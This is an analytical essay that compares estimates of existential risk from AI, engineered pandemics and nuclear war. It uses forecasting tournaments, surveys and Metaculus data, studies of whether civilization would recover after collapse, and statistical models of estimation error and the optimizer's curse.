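To avoid spreading dangerous ideas, the organisers asked whether pathogens would cause extinction or the deaths of more than 10% of people only in surveys before and after the main tournament, with no team discussion. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 73 superforecasters and 7 biological-risk experts completed the second survey, down from 89 and 14 in the first. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the two surveys. If that median were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the extinction risk from AI would be about 4 times the risk from engineered pathogens, rather than 38 times.

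The main tournament included a question about a less severe pathogen event, one that kills more than 1% of the population. Clancy gives median probabilities of 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among domain experts that an engineered pathogen will do this by 2100. Using these medians as P lowers the break-even q from 47.5% to 9.5% for the superforecasters and from 100% to 29% for the experts.

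The change only adds milder pandemics, which are less likely to end in extinction, so the starting conditional probability also falls, to 0.25% and 9.8%. Pathogens come no closer to rivaling AI, which still leads by factors of 38 and 3.

### What dividing medians can get wrong

The implied conditionals are ratios of medians, and a ratio of medians can differ a lot from the median forecaster's own ratio. Take three imaginary forecasters:

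| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the medians gives 0.1% / 2%, or 5%, although two of the three forecasters put the figure at 1% and none puts it at 5%. The 18% for AI could be wrong in the same way. So could the break-even values, because they divide a group's median for AI extinction by its median for another catastrophe. They summarize the group, but a single forecaster's thresholds could be quite different.

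The conditional probability for AI also depends on which forecasters are used. Among the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers, the AI medians were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, which imply a conditional probability of 4.8% instead of 18%. Dividing that 0.088% by the whole group's 4% for a nuclear catastrophe lowers the nuclear threshold to 2.2%, barely above the implied 1.9%. But this mixes two groups, and participants who were good at predicting others gave lower estimates for every source of risk, so their nuclear figures were probably lower too. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts at length, and may predict one another well for that reason alone.

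Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the format in which people answer. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but if answering in percentages had made the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI just five times too high, without affecting their nuclear estimate, AI's lead would almost disappear.

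### The same forecasts for 2030 and 2050

AI's lead over nuclear war appears only in the longer forecasts.

| Group and end date | Extinction from AI | Extinction from nuclear weapons | Implied nuclear conditional | Break-even nuclear conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
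| Specialists, 2030 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2% | 2% |
| Specialists, 2050 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 3.5% | 32% |
| Specialists, 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 37.5% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, and the specialists thought the two were equally likely to. Presumably few of them expected AI capable of killing everyone to exist by then. Which risk they ranked higher for 2100 therefore depends partly on when they expected such AI to arrive.

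### The 2008 conference survey

Fourteen years earlier, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll of attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Respondents guessed the chance that each hazard would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. A billion deaths was about 15% of the world population at the time, so this threshold is the closest to the tournament's definition of catastrophe.

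| Hazard | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Implied conditional | Break-even value against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 100% | |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

AI is again less likely than nuclear war or pandemics to cause a catastrophe, but more likely to cause extinction. The probability of extinction given an AI catastrophe would have to fall to 20% for AI's extinction risk to match that of nuclear war, and to 40% to match that of pandemics. If the extinction forecasts stayed the same, 40% of billion-death nuclear wars or 30% of billion-death pandemics would have to end in unrecovered collapse to match AI's existential risk.

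Taken literally, the 100% means that any AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Perhaps few respondents believed that. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the two medians may come from different groups of respondents. They advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

The survey is mainly useful as a record of what one group believed in 2008. Its respondents gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology the same 5% chance of causing extinction as AI, and a higher chance of killing a billion people.

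### Forecasts on Metaculus

Users of the prediction site Metaculus also forecast both catastrophe and near extinction. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, between June 2022 and September 2023 their estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and their estimated chance of near extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Their estimate for nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, while their estimate for nuclear near extinction stayed at 0.06%.

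The break-even value for nuclear war was therefore 83% in 2022 and 119% in 2023, so a tie went from very unlikely to impossible in a little over a year. AI's conditional probability, which was 51% and then 55%, contributed almost nothing to this change. For biotechnology, the break-even value rose from 71% to 223% because the catastrophe forecast fell from 2.21% to 1.52% while AI's risk doubled.

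"Near extinction" here means that at least 95% of people die within 25 years, which could leave 400 million alive. Those survivors might recover, so these figures are less reliable than the tournament's for estimating the risk of permanent loss. The forecasters also have little to gain from accuracy. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is to forecast survival, since nobody will be around to check if the forecast is wrong.

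Metaculus users also forecast the conditional probability directly. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), they estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of humanity. The median answer to this question, written by the user Tamay, was 68% when it had 226 forecasters and 45% when it had 241.

Multiplying the 2023 catastrophe forecast of 6.16% by those two answers gives an AI risk of 4.2% or 2.8%, and a nuclear threshold of 146% or 97%. Forecasting the conditional probability directly avoids the problem with medians, but the answers are no more stable.

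### How the AI forecasts have fared, and newer ones

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

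Faster progress is a reason to raise P(AI), but it provides little evidence about whether an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from AI if it can replace human labour by 2070. Using that figure with their original catastrophe forecasts raises the break-even value to 25% for nuclear weapons and to 125%, which is impossible, for engineered pathogens.

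The superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to distrust their timing, but nobody's record, including the experts', yet supports a particular value for the chance of extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The institute also found no meaningful link between participants' short-range accuracy and their views of long-range risks.

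In a newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

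The published results do not include extinction forecasts, so calculating a break-even value requires a probability of extinction given catastrophe from another source. The next table uses the 25% implied by the AI specialists' forecasts in the tournament, along with the nuclear specialists' forecasts of 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction.

| AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction from AI, at 25% | Break-even nuclear conditional | Implied nuclear conditional |
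|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Rapid | 10% | 2.5% | 31% | 6.9% |

Nuclear war poses a slightly greater existential risk than AI if AI progress is slow, even if civilization recovers from every collapse, but AI's risk is 4.5 times as large as nuclear war's if progress is rapid. The calculation combines two panels surveyed four years apart, so the narrow nuclear lead in the first row means little, but the difference between the rows is large. The tournament's record of underestimating AI is some reason to give more weight to the second row.

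The 2026 experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67%. Dividing the median AI risk of 10% by the median total risk of 15% gives the same result here. If the remaining 5 percentage points were all nuclear war, half of those wars would have to end in extinction or unrecovered collapse to match an AI extinction risk of 2.5%.

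## Evidence on whether civilization would recover from collapse

On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics match AI as an existential risk only if half of all collapses are permanent. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war matches AI if 7.7% of nuclear catastrophes end in permanent collapse. A collapse is permanent if the survivors die out within decades, or if they live on without rebuilding until something else kills them. Survivors might also rebuild a civilization with permanently worse prospects, but n, the non-recovery probability, does not include that outcome.

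### Whether the survivors would die out

Luisa Rodriguez did the most detailed work on this question. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), she imagined three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation. She gave her answers in words, and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) lists the probability ranges she attached to those words.

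| | Deaths | Survivors | Infrastructure | Climate | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, such as a pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | Intact | Unchanged | Below 0.01% |
| Case 2, such as a nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Major damage | Nuclear winter | 1–10% |
| Case 3, such as a nuclear and biological war | 99.99% | 800,000 | Major damage | Nuclear winter | 10–30% |

Rodriguez uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stop working at the same time for more than six months. Ord's definition is much stricter because it requires that no civilization remain anywhere. The collapses that count towards his n are therefore worse, on average, than the ones she describes.

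Rodriguez doubted that Case 1 would cause a collapse at all. If it did, she expected fighting over food and water to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. They would live for one to ten years on what was left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild a civilization from scratch, calls this the grace period. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez assumed that at least a tenth of them could keep farming.

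People can fail to learn how to live off the land. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died out in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted. Rodriguez replied that survivors would have books, and she found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the knowledge such explorers had lacked. The grace period may also be shorter than she assumed. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she said that after a 50% loss, shops and grain stores might feed everyone for only a week or two. But even with no grace period, she thought hundreds of thousands or millions of people would probably survive, most of them subsistence farmers.

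For Case 2, Rodriguez used older climate models in which temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. Farming would fail across the north but probably continue in parts of New Zealand, Australia, South America and central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. She assumed the war would destroy 55% of stored goods and expected the rest to last one to ten years.

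Fallout would not reach everyone either. Ehrlich and colleagues estimated in 1983 that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scaled that estimate down to 7.5%. Unstaffed reactors might melt down, but Australia has only one, and Chernobyl contaminated an area about a fiftieth of Australia's size.

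The climate scientist Luke Oman was far more confident that some people would survive. He put the chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the most severe nuclear winter he and his colleagues had modelled, which is 100 to 10,000 times lower than Rodriguez's range for Case 2. The estimates start from different conditions, since hers assumes that 90% of people have already died and his assumes only a certain amount of smoke. If he is right, nuclear winter adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction. Even if every nuclear catastrophe in the superforecasters' 4% caused the worst winter, the risk would be at most 0.0004%, compared with the 0.074% they forecast.

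More recent work has focused on famine. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. In a 2025 study of the environmental effects of nuclear war, the US National Academies stressed large gaps in knowledge about the fires, smoke and effects on food. Neither study gives a probability of extinction. A worse average harvest does not make extinction much more likely as long as a few regions can still feed themselves, though refugees might overwhelm those regions.

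### How fragile each group would have to be

In Case 3, the 800,000 survivors might be scattered in groups too small to last. Rodriguez estimated that repopulating the world would take at least 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors lived in evenly spread groups of ten, each group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups might hide from one another for fear of infection, but she thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would all do so for a whole generation.

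She also calculated the chance that every group dies out, assuming that their fates are independent.

| Survivors in Case 3 | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Droughts and storms are local, so it is fair to assume that they affect each group independently. That assumption fails for anything that reaches every group. If a lingering pathogen has a 10% chance of killing them all, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledged that correlation between groups would make her calculations too optimistic.

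She thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to between 80,000 and 8,000. If extinction were the only way for a collapse to become permanent, an n of 50% would require a catastrophe that killed at least 99.999% of people.

The other way is a failure to rebuild. Let e be the chance that the survivors die out within a generation, and s the chance that survivors who last longer never rebuild. Then

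n = e + (1 − e) × s

If e is at the top of Rodriguez's range, s would have to be about 50% in Case 1, 44% in Case 2 and 29% in Case 3 for n to reach 50%.

These ranges are rough. Rodriguez called her work a first step and spent only an hour or two on several of the questions. Such estimates can also change greatly. In 2022, Grilo combined Rodriguez's ranges with Metaculus forecasts and got a 0.3% chance of extinction from nuclear war this century, but he later estimated about 6 in a trillion per year, which is several million times lower on an annual basis.

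### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Ord pictures a collapsed world eventually either recovering or going extinct. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of interviews, he explains that a collapse is existential if the survivors are more likely to go extinct than to return to civilization. The value of s therefore depends on how likely recovery is to come before extinction.

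In a second study, which she drafted in 2019–20 and posted in 2022, Rodriguez estimated how long each would take. Her results fit a simple formula, which treats recovery and extinction as events that each arrive at a constant average rate. If T is the average time to recovery and E the average time to extinction, then

s = T / (T + E)

She took two extinction rates from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which makes a natural extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 a year almost impossible. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000. The table converts her recovery odds into the chance of never rebuilding.

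| How long rebuilding takes | s at 1 in 14,000 a year | s at 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| As long as all of human history, about 300,000 years | 95.5% | 26% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as the first time | 42% | 1% |
| Her pessimistic guess, 1,000–33,000 years | 7–68% | 0.1–3% |
| Her best-case guess, 100–3,700 years | 1–19% | 0.01–0.4% |

The middle column uses an upper bound on the extinction rate, so the right-hand column is the better guide to natural risks. Ord's guess is slightly lower still. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that all natural risks together are about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year.

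At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, s would reach 50% only if rebuilding took 870,000 years on average. Even Ord's 10% would correspond to about 97,000 years, many times longer than farming has existed. Slow recovery alone is therefore not enough to make half of all collapses permanent. Either something would have to block rebuilding altogether about half the time, or life after a collapse would have to be far more dangerous than it was for early humans.

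### What might block rebuilding

Recovery could stall at industrialization, which has happened only once. Farming would probably return, because it arose in several regions within about 5,000 years after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age. Britain's industrialization may have needed an unusual mixture of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. However, some economic historians think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing and were unlucky. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery centuries before Britain industrialized.

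The single case of industrialization is weaker evidence than it looks, because British industry spread abroad before other societies had time to industrialize independently. One commenter on *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* makes the same argument but calls it very speculative. Rodriguez guessed that industry arises about 10,000 years after farming, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. Even 90,000 years gives an s of 9% at the lower extinction rate.

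Survivors would also have examples and instructions that the first industrial societies lacked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. But people have lost useful skills before, even with examples in front of them. Europeans could still see the Pantheon, but they mostly lost the ability to make concrete until 1824. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher and a small group has few who surpass theirs. Rodriguez expected survivors to relearn germ theory and crop rotation from books, but was less sure about skills that people learn mainly by practice.

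She told Wiblin and Harris that she had struggled to find any vital skill that only a few people have. Plenty of chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99% of people died, and she thought the world would risk losing a critical trade only at around 99.99%. The population would recover fairly fast. At 1% growth a year, a world that had lost 90% of its people would return to its old size in about 240 years.

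Materials look like a smaller problem. Ruined cities would hold large amounts of refined metal, and seed vaults would hold traditional crop varieties. Salvaged parts could save generations of work, since the first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years to perfect. Some resources would be harder to get. People have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur, for example, so survivors would have to extract sulfur from pyrite. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Denkenberger raises the more serious worry that a catastrophe might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat and maize. Most civilizations have depended on grasses, although potatoes have supported some in South America.

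Fuel is the most discussed possible obstacle to recovery. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that little easily reached oil is left, but that plenty of coal lies near the surface. North Antelope Rochelle, an open mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which Brazil still uses to smelt steel. Forests would regrow on abandoned farmland, though a growing population would eventually need the land again. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell considered a world with no coal and thought an industrial revolution there would be very difficult at best.

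In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives quick estimates of about a 95% chance that civilization would recover with coal and 90% without it. He sees this difference as a reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, but it has only a modest effect on the ranking. With the equal split between extinction and collapse, raising n, the chance of no recovery, from 5% to 10% raises the pandemic risk from 2.5% to 3.3%.

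### Rodriguez's multipliers and later doubts

Rodriguez combined these considerations by multiplying the speed of the first industrialization by a factor for each.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and surviving goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
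| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together they make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, a part of the argument she called very speculative. Without that part, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first industrialization, so it could be slower. A slower recovery would have a limited effect, though. If industry takes 90,000 years and the survivors proceed at about half speed, they need about 165,000 years, and s is 16% at the lower extinction rate.

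When Rodriguez posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of global warming. If warming became extreme, farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new probability. A delay of 300,000 years would put s at about 26%, as in the first row of the earlier table, and a climate that ruled out farming completely would make s far higher. Extreme warming is the best candidate for a real block to recovery, but it would have to occur as well as a collapse.

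Open Philanthropy also judged recovery significantly more likely than not. It still had some doubt, for the more general reason that nobody understands very well why civilizations progress and hardly any past event has killed a substantial share of the world's population. That doubt is reasonable and makes an n of 0.01% hard to believe, but it is not a reason to think that half of all collapses would be permanent.

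### Recovery with worse prospects

A rebuilt civilization might have worse values than today's. Denkenberger suggests that a catastrophe could favour people who are nastier or less trusting, which might make cooperation between strangers harder. Rodriguez expects more continuity, because religions and political institutions have often outlasted the technology of their time. Neither estimates the chance of a permanent change for the worse, and there is little evidence on which to base an estimate.

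Repeated collapse is easier to calculate. Suppose that a rebuilt civilization reaches lasting safety with probability L and otherwise collapses again, and that each collapse is permanent with probability n. The chance that the first collapse eventually leads to permanent failure is then

N = n / (n + L − n × L)

With n at 10% and L at 50%, N is 18%. N reaches 50% only if L is about 11%, meaning that eight out of nine rebuilt civilizations collapse again. Anyone that pessimistic about rebuilt civilizations should probably be pessimistic about the present one too, in which case the first collapse would change long-term prospects less. The formula also keeps n constant, although each attempt to rebuild would use up more coal and minerals. Rodriguez thought there were enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but was much less sure there were enough to do so many times.

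Survivors would meanwhile face later disasters. Ord estimates that natural hazards would add only about 1% over a 10,000-year delay. Weapons may be a bigger danger. One commenter on Rodriguez's first study argued that some groups might regain the ability to use weapons of mass destruction before anyone restored treaties or a balance of power. A partial collapse could then be riskier than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work. Rodriguez thought scattered survivors would be hard to kill with any single attack. That argument is good for the first few years but weaker once trade and travel return.

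### What war and pandemics leave behind

A pandemic leaves buildings and farmland intact, and the survivors have more food, fuel and equipment per person. Another commenter on Rodriguez's study argued that losing half the population would not stop food production. Farming and energy make up about 15% of the world economy, and most of that goes on things people could do without. The survivors could run the best half of the farms and power stations. Food production per survivor did not break down after the Black Death.

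A third commenter thought that a disease on course to kill half of humanity would shut down industry by keeping workers at home, and that soldiers could not replace them. Both could be right, since fear might stop production during the outbreak, but most of the machines would still be there afterwards.

Nuclear war would destroy much more of what people need to rebuild than a pandemic would, and its smoke could ruin harvests for years. Hiroshima had some trains and telephones working within about three days of the bombing, but it could get help from the rest of Japan. Much less help would be available after a global war. However, such a war would probably leave some countries with working governments and industry, in which case civilization would not have collapsed in Ord's sense.

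An engineered pathogen could reach places that no missile would target and strike every group of survivors. A shared threat like this undermines Rodriguez's calculation. Islands might close their borders in time, and a disease that infects only humans might die out once the survivors were scattered. A slow or hidden infection would be more dangerous because people could carry it to the islands before anyone noticed.

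Grilo's 2022 model gives rough estimates of how physical damage affects the chance of extinction. If 10% to 95% of the population dies, the average chance is 0.04% with infrastructure and climate intact, and 2% with major damage to both. If more than 95% dies, the figures are 25% and 55%. These values partly reflect his guess that, at 99.99% deaths, damage makes extinction 100 times as likely. The smaller ratio at high death tolls makes sense, since intact factories are of little use when almost nobody is left to run them.

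If equal numbers of people survived, rebuilding should usually be easier after a pandemic than after a nuclear war. The main exceptions are pathogens that also attack crops, as mirror bacteria might, and pandemics that leave only tens of thousands of people alive.

### The estimates against the thresholds

The next table applies several values of n to two estimates. The first is Ord's pandemic figure, split equally between extinction and collapse, and compared with an AI risk of 10%. The second is the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts, with collapse ten times as likely as extinction, and compared with an AI risk of 0.38%.

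| Basis for n | n | Pandemic risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez's draft, stalled recovery only | 3% | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| MacAskill, with coal | 5% | 2.5% | 0.11% |
| MacAskill without coal, and Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| Case 3, with e at 30% and s at 3% | 32% | 7% | 0.31% |
| Break-even for nuclear war | 41% | 8.5% | 0.38% |
| Break-even for pandemics | 50% | 10% | 0.44% |

None of these estimates of n reaches either threshold. Case 3 comes fairly close, but its 32% does not apply to every collapse, because it describes a world in which only one person in 10,000 survives. If half of all nuclear catastrophes brought down civilization everywhere, the nuclear threshold would fall to 15%, and Case 3 would exceed it. But most of the wars the tournament counted as catastrophes would be far milder than Case 3. With Ord's nuclear inputs, no value of n would make nuclear war as large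 an existential risk as AI.

The case for a low n rests partly on data. Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be, farming arose several times, and large amounts of coal and metal remain within reach. These facts make it likely that survivors would have the time and materials to rebuild. Whether they would succeed is a matter of judgement. Rodriguez's 10,000 years for industry, her multipliers, MacAskill's 90% and Ord's 10% are all guesses, and there is no past global collapse to check them against. They are also not fully independent, since Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill advised her, and she and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book.

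Someone who distrusts all these guesses could instead split their confidence between the two extreme views Ord describes, which put n at 0.1% and 90%. The average reaches 50% if the pessimistic view gets about 55% of the weight. If that view gets 10%, the average is about 9%, close to the value Ord chose.

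## Estimation errors, overlapping causes and the chance that the order is wrong

Ord wrote in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". His AI estimate is exactly three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so one error of that size could make the two risks equal. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the pandemic estimate three times too low, AI's risk would be 3.3% and the pandemic risk 10%. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the nuclear war estimate three times too low, AI's risk would still be 11 times as large as that of nuclear war.

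### Turning the factor of 3 into a probability

A few assumptions turn the caption into a chance that the order is wrong. Errors in estimates like these multiply, so it is easier to work with base-10 logarithms, on which a factor of 10 is 1 and a factor of 3 is 0.477. Suppose that each estimate's error on this scale follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.477. The true risk then lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate about 68% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent. For AI and pandemics:

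- The gap between the estimates is log₁₀ 3 = 0.477.
- The standard deviation of the error in that gap is √(0.477² + 0.477²) = 0.675.
- The gap is therefore 0.477 / 0.675 = 0.707 standard deviations wide.
- A normal variable falls more than 0.707 standard deviations below its mean 24% of the time.

There is a 24% chance that engineered pandemics are really a larger risk than AI. For nuclear war, the gap is log₁₀ 100 = 2, or 2.96 standard deviations, so the chance is about 0.15%.

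An error factor of 3 may be too small. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird found it surprisingly precise for this subject and thought that even the order of magnitude might remain uncertain after years of research. The next table repeats the calculation with larger errors. Its last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between the errors.

| Typical error (one standard deviation) | Pandemics outrank AI | Nuclear war outranks AI | Pandemics, correlated errors | Nuclear war, correlated errors |
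|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 24% | 0.15% | 16% | 0.001% |
| Factor of 10 | 37% | 8% | 32% | 2% |
| Factor of 100 | 43% | 24% | 41% | 16% |

The spread of expert opinion supports the middle row better than the first. Among the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the forecasts for extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. On a log10 scale, a normal distribution with that spread has a standard deviation of about 1.25, or a factor of 18. If Ord's errors were typically that large, there would be a 39% chance that pandemics outrank AI and a 13% chance that nuclear war does. Disagreement is only a rough guide to error, though, because people can agree and all be wrong.

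The result also depends on what Ord meant by "easily". If the factor of 3 covers 95% of the possibilities instead of 68%, the chance that pandemics are a greater risk than AI is 8%. If it covers only half, the chance is 32%.

### Errors that the estimates share

Someone who thinks humanity is more fragile than it is will probably overestimate every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. An error that raises all the estimates by the same factor doesn't change their order.

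With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation of the error in the gap is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

where σ is the standard deviation for a single estimate. When ρ is 0.5 the square root equals 1, so the gap between AI and pandemics is exactly one standard deviation wide and the chance of a reversal falls from 24% to 16%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 1%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because the correlation between different people's answers doesn't reveal the correlation between one person's errors.

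Other mistakes push two estimates in opposite directions. If Ord put some catastrophes under AI that belong under pandemics, his AI figure is too high and his pandemic figure too low. A correlation of −0.5 between the errors raises the chance that the order is wrong from 24% to 28%.

### What the error model leaves out

The model's normal distribution has no upper limit, so with a typical error of a factor of 10, it gives a 16% chance that the true risk from AI is above 100%, which is impossible. The model also doesn't cap the existential risk from nuclear war at the probability of such a war. With a typical error of a factor of 100, it gives a 20% chance that this risk is above 5%, which is Ord's estimate of the probability of a full-scale war. The 24% in the last row of the table therefore requires Ord to be badly wrong about the chance of war as well as about recovery.

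It isn't clear what counts as an error in such an estimate. A commenter on Aird's essay argued that nobody can call a single degree of belief accurate or inaccurate, and that Ord probably meant new information was unlikely to change his estimate by more than a factor of 3. On that reading, the 24% is roughly the chance that further evidence would lead Ord to reverse the order.

In this model, the probability of a reversal approaches 50% as the errors grow but never reaches it, because the estimates are equally uncertain and each is as likely to be too high as too low. Making a stronger case against the ranking requires showing that the AI estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, or that it is more uncertain than the others.

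### The optimizer's curse

One such challenge is based on AI having ranked first. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest uncertain estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if no estimate is biased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) applied this to lists like Ord's. In a simple example, threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B has 1%. If an evaluator overestimates A eightfold, at 2%, and gets B nearly right, at 1.1%, A wrongly ranks first.

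The full model is a simulation with three main assumptions:

- The evaluator considers 100 threats, including ones dismissed after a quick look.
- True risks start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 2, so threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
- Each estimate has an independent error, typically a factor of 100 in either direction.

In the median run, the top threat's estimated risk was about 60,000 times its true risk. The top threat typically had an estimated 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, when its true chance was about 1 in a million. With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate was around 1,000 times. Reducing the typical error to a factor of 10 made the overestimate roughly 100 times smaller.

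In another version of the simulation, which is more relevant to nuclear war, half the threats were "grounded", with estimates typically off by a factor of 10, and half were "speculative", with estimates typically off by a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's AI figure is only 100 times his nuclear figure, so titotal concluded that Ord could reasonably rank nuclear war first if he thought his AI estimate was much more uncertain than his nuclear one, but did not say that he should.

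### How much more uncertain the AI figure would have to be

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a starting belief about how common different values are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls their method hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which adjusts each estimate based on the group it belongs to.

The correction is simple if titotal's power law is the prior. Let F be the typical error in an estimate, as a factor. Away from the upper and lower limits, the median true risk is the estimate divided by

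e^((ln F)²)

This is about 3.3 when F is 3, and about 200 when F is 10. If every estimate has the same F, the correction divides them all by the same number and their order doesn't change. MaxReith, a commenter on titotal's post, likewise argued that when the errors are equally large, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though its estimate is too high.

The order can change if the AI figure is more uncertain than the others. If F is 3 for both pandemics and nuclear war, the corrected risks are 1% for pandemics and 0.03% for nuclear war.

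| Typical error in the AI figure (F) | Corrected AI risk | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | First |
| 4.6 | 1% | Level with pandemics |
| 10 | 0.05% | Below pandemics, just above nuclear war |
| 11 | 0.03% | Level with nuclear war |

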